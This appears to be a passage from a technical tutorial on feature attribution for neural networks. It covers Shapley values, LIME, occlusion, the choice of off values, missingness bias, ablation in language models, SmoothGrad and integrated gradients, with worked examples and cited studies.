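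The coefficient F(∅) is the average of all the masked outputs. For a single feature, −2F({i}) is the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. This difference is the score from the equally weighted fit, and game theorists call it the Banzhaf value. The coefficients of larger sets measure interactions.

In the example, F(∅) is 0.75 and the other three coefficients are all −0.25. With both features on, the expansion gives the correct value, 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. Without the last term, the result would be 1.25, which is the equally weighted fit's prediction.

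The terms are uncorrelated over the full set of masks, so the variance of the masked outputs is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding F(∅). Here, each of the two features contributes 0.0625 to the variance, and so does their interaction. The interaction is also visible in the outputs, since switching on either feature alone adds 1 to the all-off output, and switching on both also adds only 1.

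Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list formulas that convert these coefficients into other scores. The one for Shapley values is

φᵢ = −2 · Σ F(S)/|S|

where the sum covers the sets that contain feature i and have an odd number of members. Interactions between two features therefore drop out of Shapley values completely, while each interaction between three features contributes equally to the scores of all three. With only two features there are no larger odd sets, which is why the Shapley values and the equally weighted fit agree in the example. With three features that all have to be on for an output of 1, the Shapley values are 1/3 each and the equally weighted fit gives 1/4.

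### What a linear summary leaves out

The expansion for "both features are needed", which Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use as an illustration, has the same single-feature coefficients as the redundancy example. Only the average and the sign of the interaction differ. Very different behaviour can therefore produce the same scores:

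| How the output depends on two features | v(∅), v({1}), v({2}), v({1, 2}) | Occlusion | Shapley values and equal-weight fit | Variance explained by the equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 100% |
| Either is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 67% |
| Both are needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 67% |
| One alone is worse than both | 0, 5, 5, 2 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 11% |

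A user who sees Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 for two features can't tell whether removing one feature would halve the output, leave it unchanged or reduce it to zero. Reporting occlusion scores alongside them would distinguish these cases and take very little extra computation.

The last row is a sickness score from another of Lundberg and Lee's study questions. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. Participants' explanations agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, so Shapley values may well match people's intuitions about sharing credit. But the cough's value of 1 does not predict the effect of removing the cough, which would raise the score from 2 to 5 rather than lower it to 1.

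A linear fit can explain a rapidly shrinking share of the variance as more features interact. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of ten features is on, and 0 otherwise. The equally weighted fit then explains only about 1% of the variance and gives each feature a score of 0.002. A random mask almost always leaves on at least one of the other nine features, so switching any particular feature rarely changes the output. The Shapley values are still 0.1 each, because they give more weight to masks with few features on.

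Sokol and Flach give an example from a real image network. LIME divided a photograph of an Eskimo dog into 11 segments and gave two neighbouring ones scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the higher-scoring segment on, the network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. Adding the other raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points rather than the 30 expected from its score. With the whole picture on, the probability was 83%. The 77% may partly reflect outlines that remained visible when the other segments were filled with their average colour, but the linear scores still predicted these masked outputs poorly.

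Language has many interactions of this kind. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one score per word give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, which doesn't show that the words are positive only as a pair. Masking "never" changes the classifier's output from positive to negative. The paper also reports that, in a picture of a dog with a basketball, the patches showing the dog and the ball interact positively, while different parts of the dog interact negatively. The negative interactions indicate redundancy, since the parts together contribute less than the sum of their separate effects.

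To measure how much interactions between features matter, Butler and colleagues compared a linear model fitted with the lasso to a method that includes interactions, using film reviews, question answering and image captions. With more masks, the linear model's accuracy levelled off while the other method kept improving. On average, the other method's predictions of the network's outputs on masked inputs were about 15% to 25% more faithful. The plateau is good evidence that the linear model's remaining error came from leaving out interactions, because errors from too few masks would have kept shrinking.

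Including interactions makes an explanation longer and requires more computation. A review of 512 words has 130,816 pairs of words and more than 22 million triples. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that check every interaction up to a given size can handle only about 20 features. Their own method reaches about 1,000 by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that each of these involves few features, and it can fail when this isn't true. In two of the tasks that Butler and colleagues studied, about 200 coefficients were enough to predict the masked outputs as well as the full fitted expansion did, but 200 interacting terms are still much harder to read than a heat map.

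### Cost and sampling error

The gradient explains every feature with one forward pass and one backward pass. On/off methods need more runs of the network, and the number depends on how many combinations they try:

| Method | Network runs | With 11 image segments | With 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | d + 1 | 12 | 101 |
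| LIME or sampled KernelSHAP | chosen by the user | often thousands | often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | up to 2^d | 2,048 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks when they timed LIME on random forests, and Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for each method on small images of handwritten digits. The runs don't depend on one another, so with enough hardware they can be done in parallel, which takes less time but the same amount of computation.

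Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most inputs, so programs estimate them from a sample of orders or masks. In the redundancy example, x₁ is equally likely to get a credit of 1 or 0 in each random order. After N orders, the standard error of its estimated value is 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. Each additional digit of precision requires a hundred times as many orders.

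Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on two decision trees and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orders to reach a similar accuracy. LIME's scores could differ significantly from the Shapley values, and more samples would not correct this because LIME weights the masks differently. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) finds that nearly all of KernelSHAP's sampling error is variance rather than bias. The spread between repeated runs is therefore a good guide to how far an estimate is from the exact value.

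An explanation from random masks also changes when we run the program again on the same input. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, point out that only fixing the random seed, the number that determines which masks the program draws, guarantees the same result. Fixing the seed makes the explanation reproducible but not more accurate. It is better to hold back some masks and test the fitted scores on them. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, existing implementations of LIME don't do this and may therefore fit the peculiarities of a small sample.

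### Grouping pixels into patches

Occluding a 299 × 299 pixel image one pixel at a time would take 89,402 runs, and most would show almost no change in the output because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Grouping the pixels into 11 segments reduces occlusion to 12 runs and makes it practical to compute exact Shapley values.

Grouping features can also reveal effects that switching them off individually would miss. If we treat x₁ and x₂ in the redundancy example as one feature, switching it off lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the pair a score of 1. But grouping hides every interaction within the group, so the explanation no longer shows that either input alone would have been enough.

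Opposite effects within a group can cancel out. In the earlier three-feature linear model, the removal effects were 0.3, 1.0 and −0.8. If we group the last two, their joint effect is 0.2, so the group ranks below the first feature even though it contains the two features with the largest effects. The same could happen if a segment contained evidence both for and against "wolf".

Segmentation programs usually group pixels by colour and position, without information about what the network uses, so the segments may not match it. Smaller segments don't necessarily solve this problem. Sokol and Flach note that small segments tend to have a uniform colour, so filling them with their average colour may remove very little. Some properties also aren't confined to particular segments, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is present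 throughout the picture, so no combination of visible and hidden segments can explain the label.

### What happens between on and off

Switching a feature on and off gives the network's output at only two values of that feature. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug as f(x) = 4x(1 − x), where x is the dose as a fraction of the maximum. The predicted benefit is 0 at the full dose, x = 1, and also 0 when the dose is switched off by setting it to zero. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values therefore all give the dose a score of zero, although the model predicts the maximum benefit of 1 at half the dose.

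The gradient does detect this effect, so this case is the reverse of saturation. The gradient is −4 at the full dose, which predicts a gain of 0.4 if we reduce the dose by 0.1. The actual gain is 0.36.

For this reason, Han and colleagues argue that fitting a model with on/off inputs to a network with continuous inputs isn't true function approximation. In a nonlinear network, dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and its off value gives only an average rate of change, which may not be close to the slope at the point of interest.

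## What does it mean to switch a feature off?

An on/off score measures how the output changes when a feature's value is replaced with an off value, so choosing a different off value can change the score a great deal. Switching features off can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data, so part of the change in output may occur because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing.

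### Off values and the questions they answer

| Off value | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of having this value instead of zero |
| Training average | The effect of having this value instead of a typical one |
| Blur | The effect of fine detail in this part of the picture |
| Random draw from the training data (marginal) | The average effect of swapping in another case's value, whatever the other features are |
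| Random draw from training cases that match the remaining features (conditional) | What this value adds to what the remaining features already imply |

Switching a pixel off by setting it to zero usually makes it black. A pixel that is already black doesn't change, so it gets a score of zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

The average can be a value that never occurs. Suppose half the patients in the training data for the earlier drug model, f(x) = 4x(1 − x), received no drug and half received the full dose. The average dose is 0.5, which nobody received, and the model predicts a benefit of 1 at that dose. A random draw gives a dose of 0 or 1, and the model predicts a benefit of 0 for both. For a patient on the full dose, the dose therefore scores −1 if the off value is the average and 0 if it is a random draw.

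Marginal and conditional draws differ when features are related. Suppose a table has two yes/no columns, x₁ and x₂. Each is 1 in half the rows, and the two agree in 90% of rows. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. At the input (1, 1), three off values give these results:

| Off value | Average output with x₁ off | Drop for x₁ | Drop for x₂ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
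| Marginal draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional draw | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |

With conditional draws, x₁ is probably 1 when x₂ = 1, so switching x₁ off lowers the average output only to 0.9. With both off, the average is 0.5. Switching x₂ on first raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, and switching x₂ on second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, 0.2. x₂ gets a positive score even though the model ignores it, because it carries information about x₁.

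Marginal draws correctly give x₂ a score of zero, but they create unusual inputs. With x₁ off, half the draws produce the combination (0, 1), which makes up only 5% of the training data. We therefore have to choose between inputs that look like the data and scores that reflect only what the model uses.

### Words, image segments and table columns

Text is the easiest kind of data to mask. Sokol and Flach point out that many text classifiers accept input of any length, so we can delete a word without choosing an off value, and each mask gives exactly one shortened text. But the shortened text can be something hardly anyone would write. For example, deleting "fails" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting never to impress".

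The colour used to fill the switched-off parts of a picture can change the explanation. In Sokol and Flach's photograph of an Eskimo dog, with only one segment left visible, the probability was 77% when LIME filled the other segments with their average colours but only 9% when they were filled with black. The same segment can therefore look almost sufficient or almost useless, depending on the fill colour.

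Sokol and Flach conclude that the average colours didn't remove the information. Black hides the outlines that average colours leave visible, but it creates a sharp border around the visible segment. It is also neutral only if the network doesn't associate black with any class. The 9% may therefore be too low, and the 77% is probably too high. Covering a segment with another object or painting in a plausible background would look more natural, but both are hard to automate.

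For numerical columns, the borders between the ranges, or bins, determine which values count as off. Sokol and Flach use the example of a column with the bins "below 5", "5 up to 7" and "7 or more". For a row with the value 6.5, the first and last bins both count as off.

To see what the borders do, take the model f(x) = x/10, with all values from 0 to 10 equally likely. We score the column by the average output with it on minus the average output with it off:

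| Input | Output | Gradient | "On" bin | Average on | Average off | On/off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.01 | 0.501 | 0.1 | 5 up to 7 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| 6.99 | 0.699 | 0.1 | 5 up to 7 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| 7.01 | 0.701 | 0.1 | 7 or more | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The inputs 6.99 and 7.01 are almost the same, but the score quadruples between them because they fall on different sides of a bin border. The inputs 5.01 and 6.99 are much further apart but get identical explanations, although the output rises by 0.198. The model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the bins alone cause both problems.

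Merging all the other bins into a single "off" state loses more information. Suppose a model outputs 0 in the lowest bin, 0.5 in the middle one and 1 in the highest. If the outer bins are equally likely, their average output is 0.5, so an input in the middle bin gets a score of zero even though moving it to either outer bin changes the output by 0.5.

Switching off a column also involves chance, because many values lie outside the bin. Sokol and colleagues explain that LIME picks a value at random from a normal distribution fitted to the data in a bin, so the same mask can give different outputs. They suggest drawing rows of ordinary values first, then recording which bins they fall in. This removes the need to turn bins back into values, but the drawn rows have to stay close to the one we are explaining. Sokol and Flach also recommend using a decision tree to place the bin borders where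 the model's predictions change, instead of basing them on the data's distribution.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

We can learn little about how a network behaves on photographs full of black squares from how it behaves on ordinary ones. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left the patches out of the input, which is possible because a transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches.

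With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares slightly resembles. Its predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. After they removed a quarter of the image, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

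Jain and colleagues call this distortion "missingness bias". Their main comparison changes both the network and the method of removing patches, so it doesn't isolate the effect of black squares. But they also trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, and masking then changed its predictions much less. The visible patches must have contained useful information that the ordinary network didn't use.

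The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours for switched-off patches and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its switched-off patches were left out instead of coloured in.

They also removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, a random explanation did about as well as the network's own, because masking almost any patches changed the prediction. For the transformer, its own explanation worked best. A drop in the output after masking is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless we compare it with the drop from masking random features.

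Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same problem in medical models. A vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but it switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Following Jain and colleagues, they measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

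bias = Σ q(c) · log( q(c)/p(c) )

Here q(c) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p(c) is the same share for intact inputs. If a model splits intact scans equally between two classes but labels 90% of masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2) ≈ 0.37.

This measure can miss errors, because if equal numbers of scans switch in each direction, the shares stay the same and the bias is zero. The measured bias can also be large without any fault in the model, because even an ideal classifier should choose the more common class every time when a mask hides nearly everything.

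Dependence on unusual inputs also makes it possible to build a model that misleads on/off explanations about which features it uses.

### No off value is both empty and familiar

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the off value also affects comparisons between explanation methods. They studied the deletion test, which switches off an image's pixels in order of their scores. A method does better on this test the faster the output falls. When they compared more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 images, the ranking changed greatly with the off value.

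They proved that this happens even for linear models. With zero as the off value, occlusion and other methods that multiply the slope by the feature's value give the best scores. If "off" means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the plain gradient is best. The earlier linear model, 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ at (0.1, 10), shows why. With zero as the off value, x₂ ranks first. Adding the noise, which averages 0.5, changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Whether a deletion test favours gradients or removal scores can therefore depend on how it deletes features.

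A good off value should remove information and keep the image similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fell, and similarity by how far the image's internal representation was from familiar ones. None of the existing off values did well on both. Even a generative model that fills in realistic content didn't, since that content can bring back information.

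Most off values still produced a confident prediction when every pixel was off. This matters for Shapley values, which divide the difference between the original output and the output with everything off. If the all-off image looks like a particular class to the network, the scores partly describe that image. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, an image that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but the "off" state then depends on the network, so two networks are no longer tested in the same way.

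### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to train a new network on masked images, as Shah and colleagues did to test gradients. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They set the pixels that an explanation method scores highest to the average colour in every training and test image, then train the new network. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels couldn't replace.

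Their results with random pixels show how misleading a test without retraining can be:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, after retraining | 63.53% |

The pictures still contained most of the information needed to identify the object, although the original network could no longer use it. But the new network may also have learned to use features that the original one ignored, so fixing the unfamiliarity may not account for all of the 63 points recovered.

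In ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

In Hooker and colleagues' artificial example, the original and retrained models depend on different features. The data have 16 columns, of which only four contain information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but a retrained model's accuracy stayed the same. They treat the fall as an error caused by not retraining, but it happened because the original model did depend on those 12 columns. The 12 share their noise with the four informative columns, so a least-squares model gives them nonzero weights to cancel it out.

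The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle from photographs of birds. Neither method uses information about the network. After retraining with half of each image removed, accuracy was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle, because a network can guess missing pixels from their neighbours but can't reconstruct a bird that the rectangle covers.

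Song and colleagues then blurred the score maps of various methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it makes the selected areas more compact. It improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A method can therefore do well in ROAR because it selects large blobs, and Hooker and colleagues' ranking of methods may partly reflect this.

### Remedies for masked inputs

Conditional sampling keeps the masked inputs realistic by filling gaps with values that fit the remaining features. It requires a second model to predict the missing features, and that model's errors carry over into the explanation. It also gives credit to related features that the original model ignores, as the example with x₁ and x₂ showed. Conditional sampling is a reasonable choice if we want to know what information a feature adds to the others, but it is a poor way to check whether a model uses a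 particular feature.

Training with masks works well when it is possible. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, LIME explanations of the retrained network worked better than random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. That is practical for one network of that size, but impractical for a very large model and impossible for a model available only through a company's online interface. Retraining also produces a different network from the one in use. Training with masks from the start avoids this problem.

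Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction called MCal that takes less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact ones as often as possible. In tests on scans, medical questions and patient records, MCal reduced the bias and often did as well as or better than retraining. In XGBoost, a widely used program for tabular data, the built-in handling of missing values sometimes made the bias worse.

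However, MCal is fitted to recover the original prediction even when the mask has removed the evidence for it, so it could hide some real losses of information along with the bias. Low bias after the correction therefore isn't enough to show that the resulting scores are right.

### Zero and mean ablation in language models

Researchers also switch off parts inside a language model, a method they call ablation. They often ablate attention heads, small units that move information from one word to another. No output value means that a head is "absent", so researchers usually replace its output with zero, its average or its output on a different text.

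*Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head's output averages 10 and varies between 9 and 11, zero ablation changes it by about 10 and mean ablation by at most 1. Later parts of the model may depend on the constant 10 without using the head to distinguish one text from another.

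Zero ablation and mean ablation can give opposite results. An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested which attention head drives a signal for repeated phrases in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Zero ablation of head 3 in layer 12 reduced the signal by 57%, which suggests that the head drives it, but mean ablation raised the signal by 7%, which suggests that it doesn't. The experiment covered a single layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from one run.

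Larger comparisons suggest that the two kinds of ablation disagree more when units' average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off the 1% of units most involved in various rules of grammar and compared how much accuracy dropped under each kind of ablation. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the correlation between the drops was 0.988 to 0.999. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero. This fits the explanation in terms of averages, since setting a unit to zero is nearly the same as setting it to its average when that average is near zero.

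The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference for attention heads too. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off the five heads most important for school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap well within the variation between runs.

Replacing most of a model is riskier than replacing a few heads. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. The model still made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were averages, and 3% when they were outputs from other texts. Much of what a model computes works against the word it predicts, and replacing it with zeros removes that opposition, so the 33% overstates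 how much the selected components can do. Repeating an ablation with a second off value takes only one more set of runs and would reveal cases like this.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, suggest choosing the off value that does the least damage. They separate two effects of replacing a component's output. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the current input, and "spoofing" is the harm from inserting false or inconsistent information. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimises the average loss:

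a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the model's original output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them.

For example, suppose a component's output A is 0 for half the inputs and 2 for the rest, and the model outputs A². The original outputs are 0 and 4. If L is the squared difference, the losses are:

| Replacement for A | Model output | Average loss |
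|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8 |
| Random draw from another input | 0 or 4 | 8 |
| Average, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Optimal constant, √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 4 |

None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so they all remove the same information. The loss above 4 must come from the replacement itself. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input has a lower average loss than the optimal constant.

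They applied this to GPT-2-small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from random draws and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. So for a typical component, nearly 90% of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing.

Finding the constant requires a separate optimisation for each component or group of components, and the result applies only to the chosen task. Because the constant does the least harm only on average, it may still be misleading for a particular input. Some spoofing can also remain if every possible value conveys something to the rest of the model.

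Choosing the off value that changes the model's output least is safe only if all the candidates remove the same information. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, uses this rule on the grounds that larger changes are more likely to come from unfamiliar inputs. But an off value can have a small effect because it removes very little. For the Eskimo dog, the rule would select the average colours, which left the probability at 77%, over black. Those colours come from the hidden segments, so they still carry information about the picture, whereas a constant colour such as black does not.

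## Can averaging gradients over a finite range close the gap?

Averaging gradients over a range of inputs smooths out the fluctuations that make a single gradient unreliable, and it can reveal effects that a single gradient misses when the function is flat at the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages them along a line from the off values to the input. The scores then describe a finite range instead of a point, so they depend on which range we choose.

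### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to explain why gradient maps look speckled. They added noise too faint to see to a photograph. The network still classified it correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly. They therefore averaged the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a new draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With enough draws, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x.

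We can calculate this average exactly for the earlier sine example, whose derivative is 1 + 10·cos(1000x). The noise multiplies the oscillating part by exp(−(1000σ)²/2):

| σ | Factor | Slope at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 6.62 | −8.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.61 | 4.41 | −4.98 |
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One full wave is about 0.006 long. Averaging the gradient over noise much narrower than that leaves most of the fluctuation, while averaging over noise with σ = 0.01 gives the slope of the underlying line at both inputs.

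SmoothGrad does much less about saturation, because the noise has to reach the sloping part of the function, which can be far from the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the averaged slope is the probability that the noise moves x below 1, where the function still rises. This probability is 0.16 when σ is 1, 0.02 when σ is 0.5 and practically zero when σ is 0.1.

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, so their results don't show that the clearer maps are more accurate. The best noise level also varied from image to image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, as happens in half of the draws for a pure white pixel.

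The quotient (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h gives a similar average without random noise. It is the average slope between x − h and x + h, and it takes two model evaluations per feature. *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) uses this quotient so that repeated runs give the same explanation and the method works without access to gradients. Rounding errors dominate if h is too small, and the function's curvature distorts the result if h is too large, so the program searches for a suitable value.

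### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line that starts at a baseline x′, the input with every feature at its off value. They then multiply each average slope by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In a linear model, this is the removal effect from the first example, the slope times the distance from the off value. In any network with a continuous output, the scores sum to the total change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness. The proof takes two lines:

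d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ IGᵢ(x)

The first line is the chain rule, and the second integrates both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between linear regions, but this doesn't affect the result because the output itself doesn't jump.

With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of switching it off. The saturated function therefore scores 1 at x = 2, but the drug model still scores zero at the full dose because the rise and fall along the path cancel.

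In the redundancy example, where either input alone is enough, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises both inputs together. Both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). These scores match the Shapley values and, like them, don't predict the effect of switching off only one input. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of switching off all inputs at once.

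A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually gave a sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum against the actual change in output. For a change from 0 to 1 in the sine example, 300 points give a score of 0.99, close to the correct 1.008. With 20 points the score is −0.66, an error that this check would catch.

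They also used the method to find a design flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms, because the flaw made the network treat them identically.

### SmoothGrad as a linear fit

SmoothGrad gives the same result, on average, as fitting a linear surrogate to the network's outputs on noisy inputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved this for a variant of LIME that they call C-LIME, for "continuous LIME". C-LIME draws inputs a from a Gaussian distribution centred on x and fits w·a + b to the outputs f(a) by least squares, with equal weight on every draw. Let Σ now stand for the covariance matrix of the noise. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives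 Σw = cov(a, f(a)), so the fitted slopes are

w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

The link to gradients is Stein's lemma. With one feature, Σ is just σ², and the Gaussian density p satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ². Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da

SmoothGrad estimates the last integral, which is the average slope under the noise. Dividing by σ² shows that this average equals C-LIME's slope. With several features, the same argument gives cov(a, f(a)) = Σ·E[∇f(a)], so both methods have the expected value Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)).

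SmoothGrad's slopes therefore give the linear forecast of the output with the lowest mean squared error over the noise. Increasing σ makes the forecast somewhat less accurate close to the input and more accurate further away.

The proof doesn't work for outputs that jump. A step function has a slope of zero on both sides of the step, so SmoothGrad gives zero. C-LIME gives a nonzero value because the function's covariance with the input is positive. The equivalence therefore holds for ReLU networks but not for random forests.

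It also doesn't equate gradients with on/off explanations, because C-LIME changes every feature by a continuous random amount and never switches one off. C-LIME also drops LIME's closeness weights and its limit on the number of features. In the redundancy example with σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give almost zero for each input, while the equally weighted fit over masks gives 0.5.

### How many samples each method needs

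Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many samples are enough to come within a distance e of the expected explanation with probability 1 − δ. C is a constant and d is the number of features:

| Method | Assumption | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradient has length at most G | C · (G/e)² · ln(d/δ) |
| C-LIME | Output stays between −1 and 1 | C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(eσ², eσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)² |

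The bound for C-LIME has an extra factor of d, partly because each gradient contains d slopes, while each run of the network gives C-LIME only one output. If the network is exactly linear, one gradient gives all d slopes, but C-LIME needs at least d + 1 outputs to fit the slopes and the constant.

However, these bounds give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, and they rest on different assumptions, so they don't prove that SmoothGrad always needs fewer samples. In the sine example, it needs more. With σ = 0.01, the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.7. The outputs stay within 0.01 of a straight line, and the slope of a line fitted to 100 of them has a standard error of only 0.07. SmoothGrad would need about 100 times as many samples to match this precision, because differentiating a fast wave greatly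 increases its amplitude. With many features, C-LIME's extra factor of d could outweigh its advantage in precision.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, about 100 samples were enough for SmoothGrad and C-LIME to nearly agree, far fewer than the bounds require. SmoothGrad came close to its expected value faster. But the networks were small, with 2 to 15 inputs, so the results are little evidence about images. In the main tests, the noise was also as wide as each feature's spread in the data, so the neighbourhood covered much of the dataset.

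### When LIME resembles integrated gradients

LIME with real on/off masks has a looser connection to integrated gradients. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) studied the standard image version and proved that, for a linear model, a segment's score is the sum over its pixels of the slope times the difference between the pixel and its fill colour. Integrated gradients gives exactly the same total if the filled picture is the baseline, whatever the width of LIME's neighbourhood.

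Real networks aren't linear, so the paper compared the two methods on 1,000 images per network. It took the five highest-scoring segments from each method and divided the number of segments on both lists by the number on at least one. A score of 1 means the lists contain the same segments, and choosing each list at random from 60 segments gives about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of top five |
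|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
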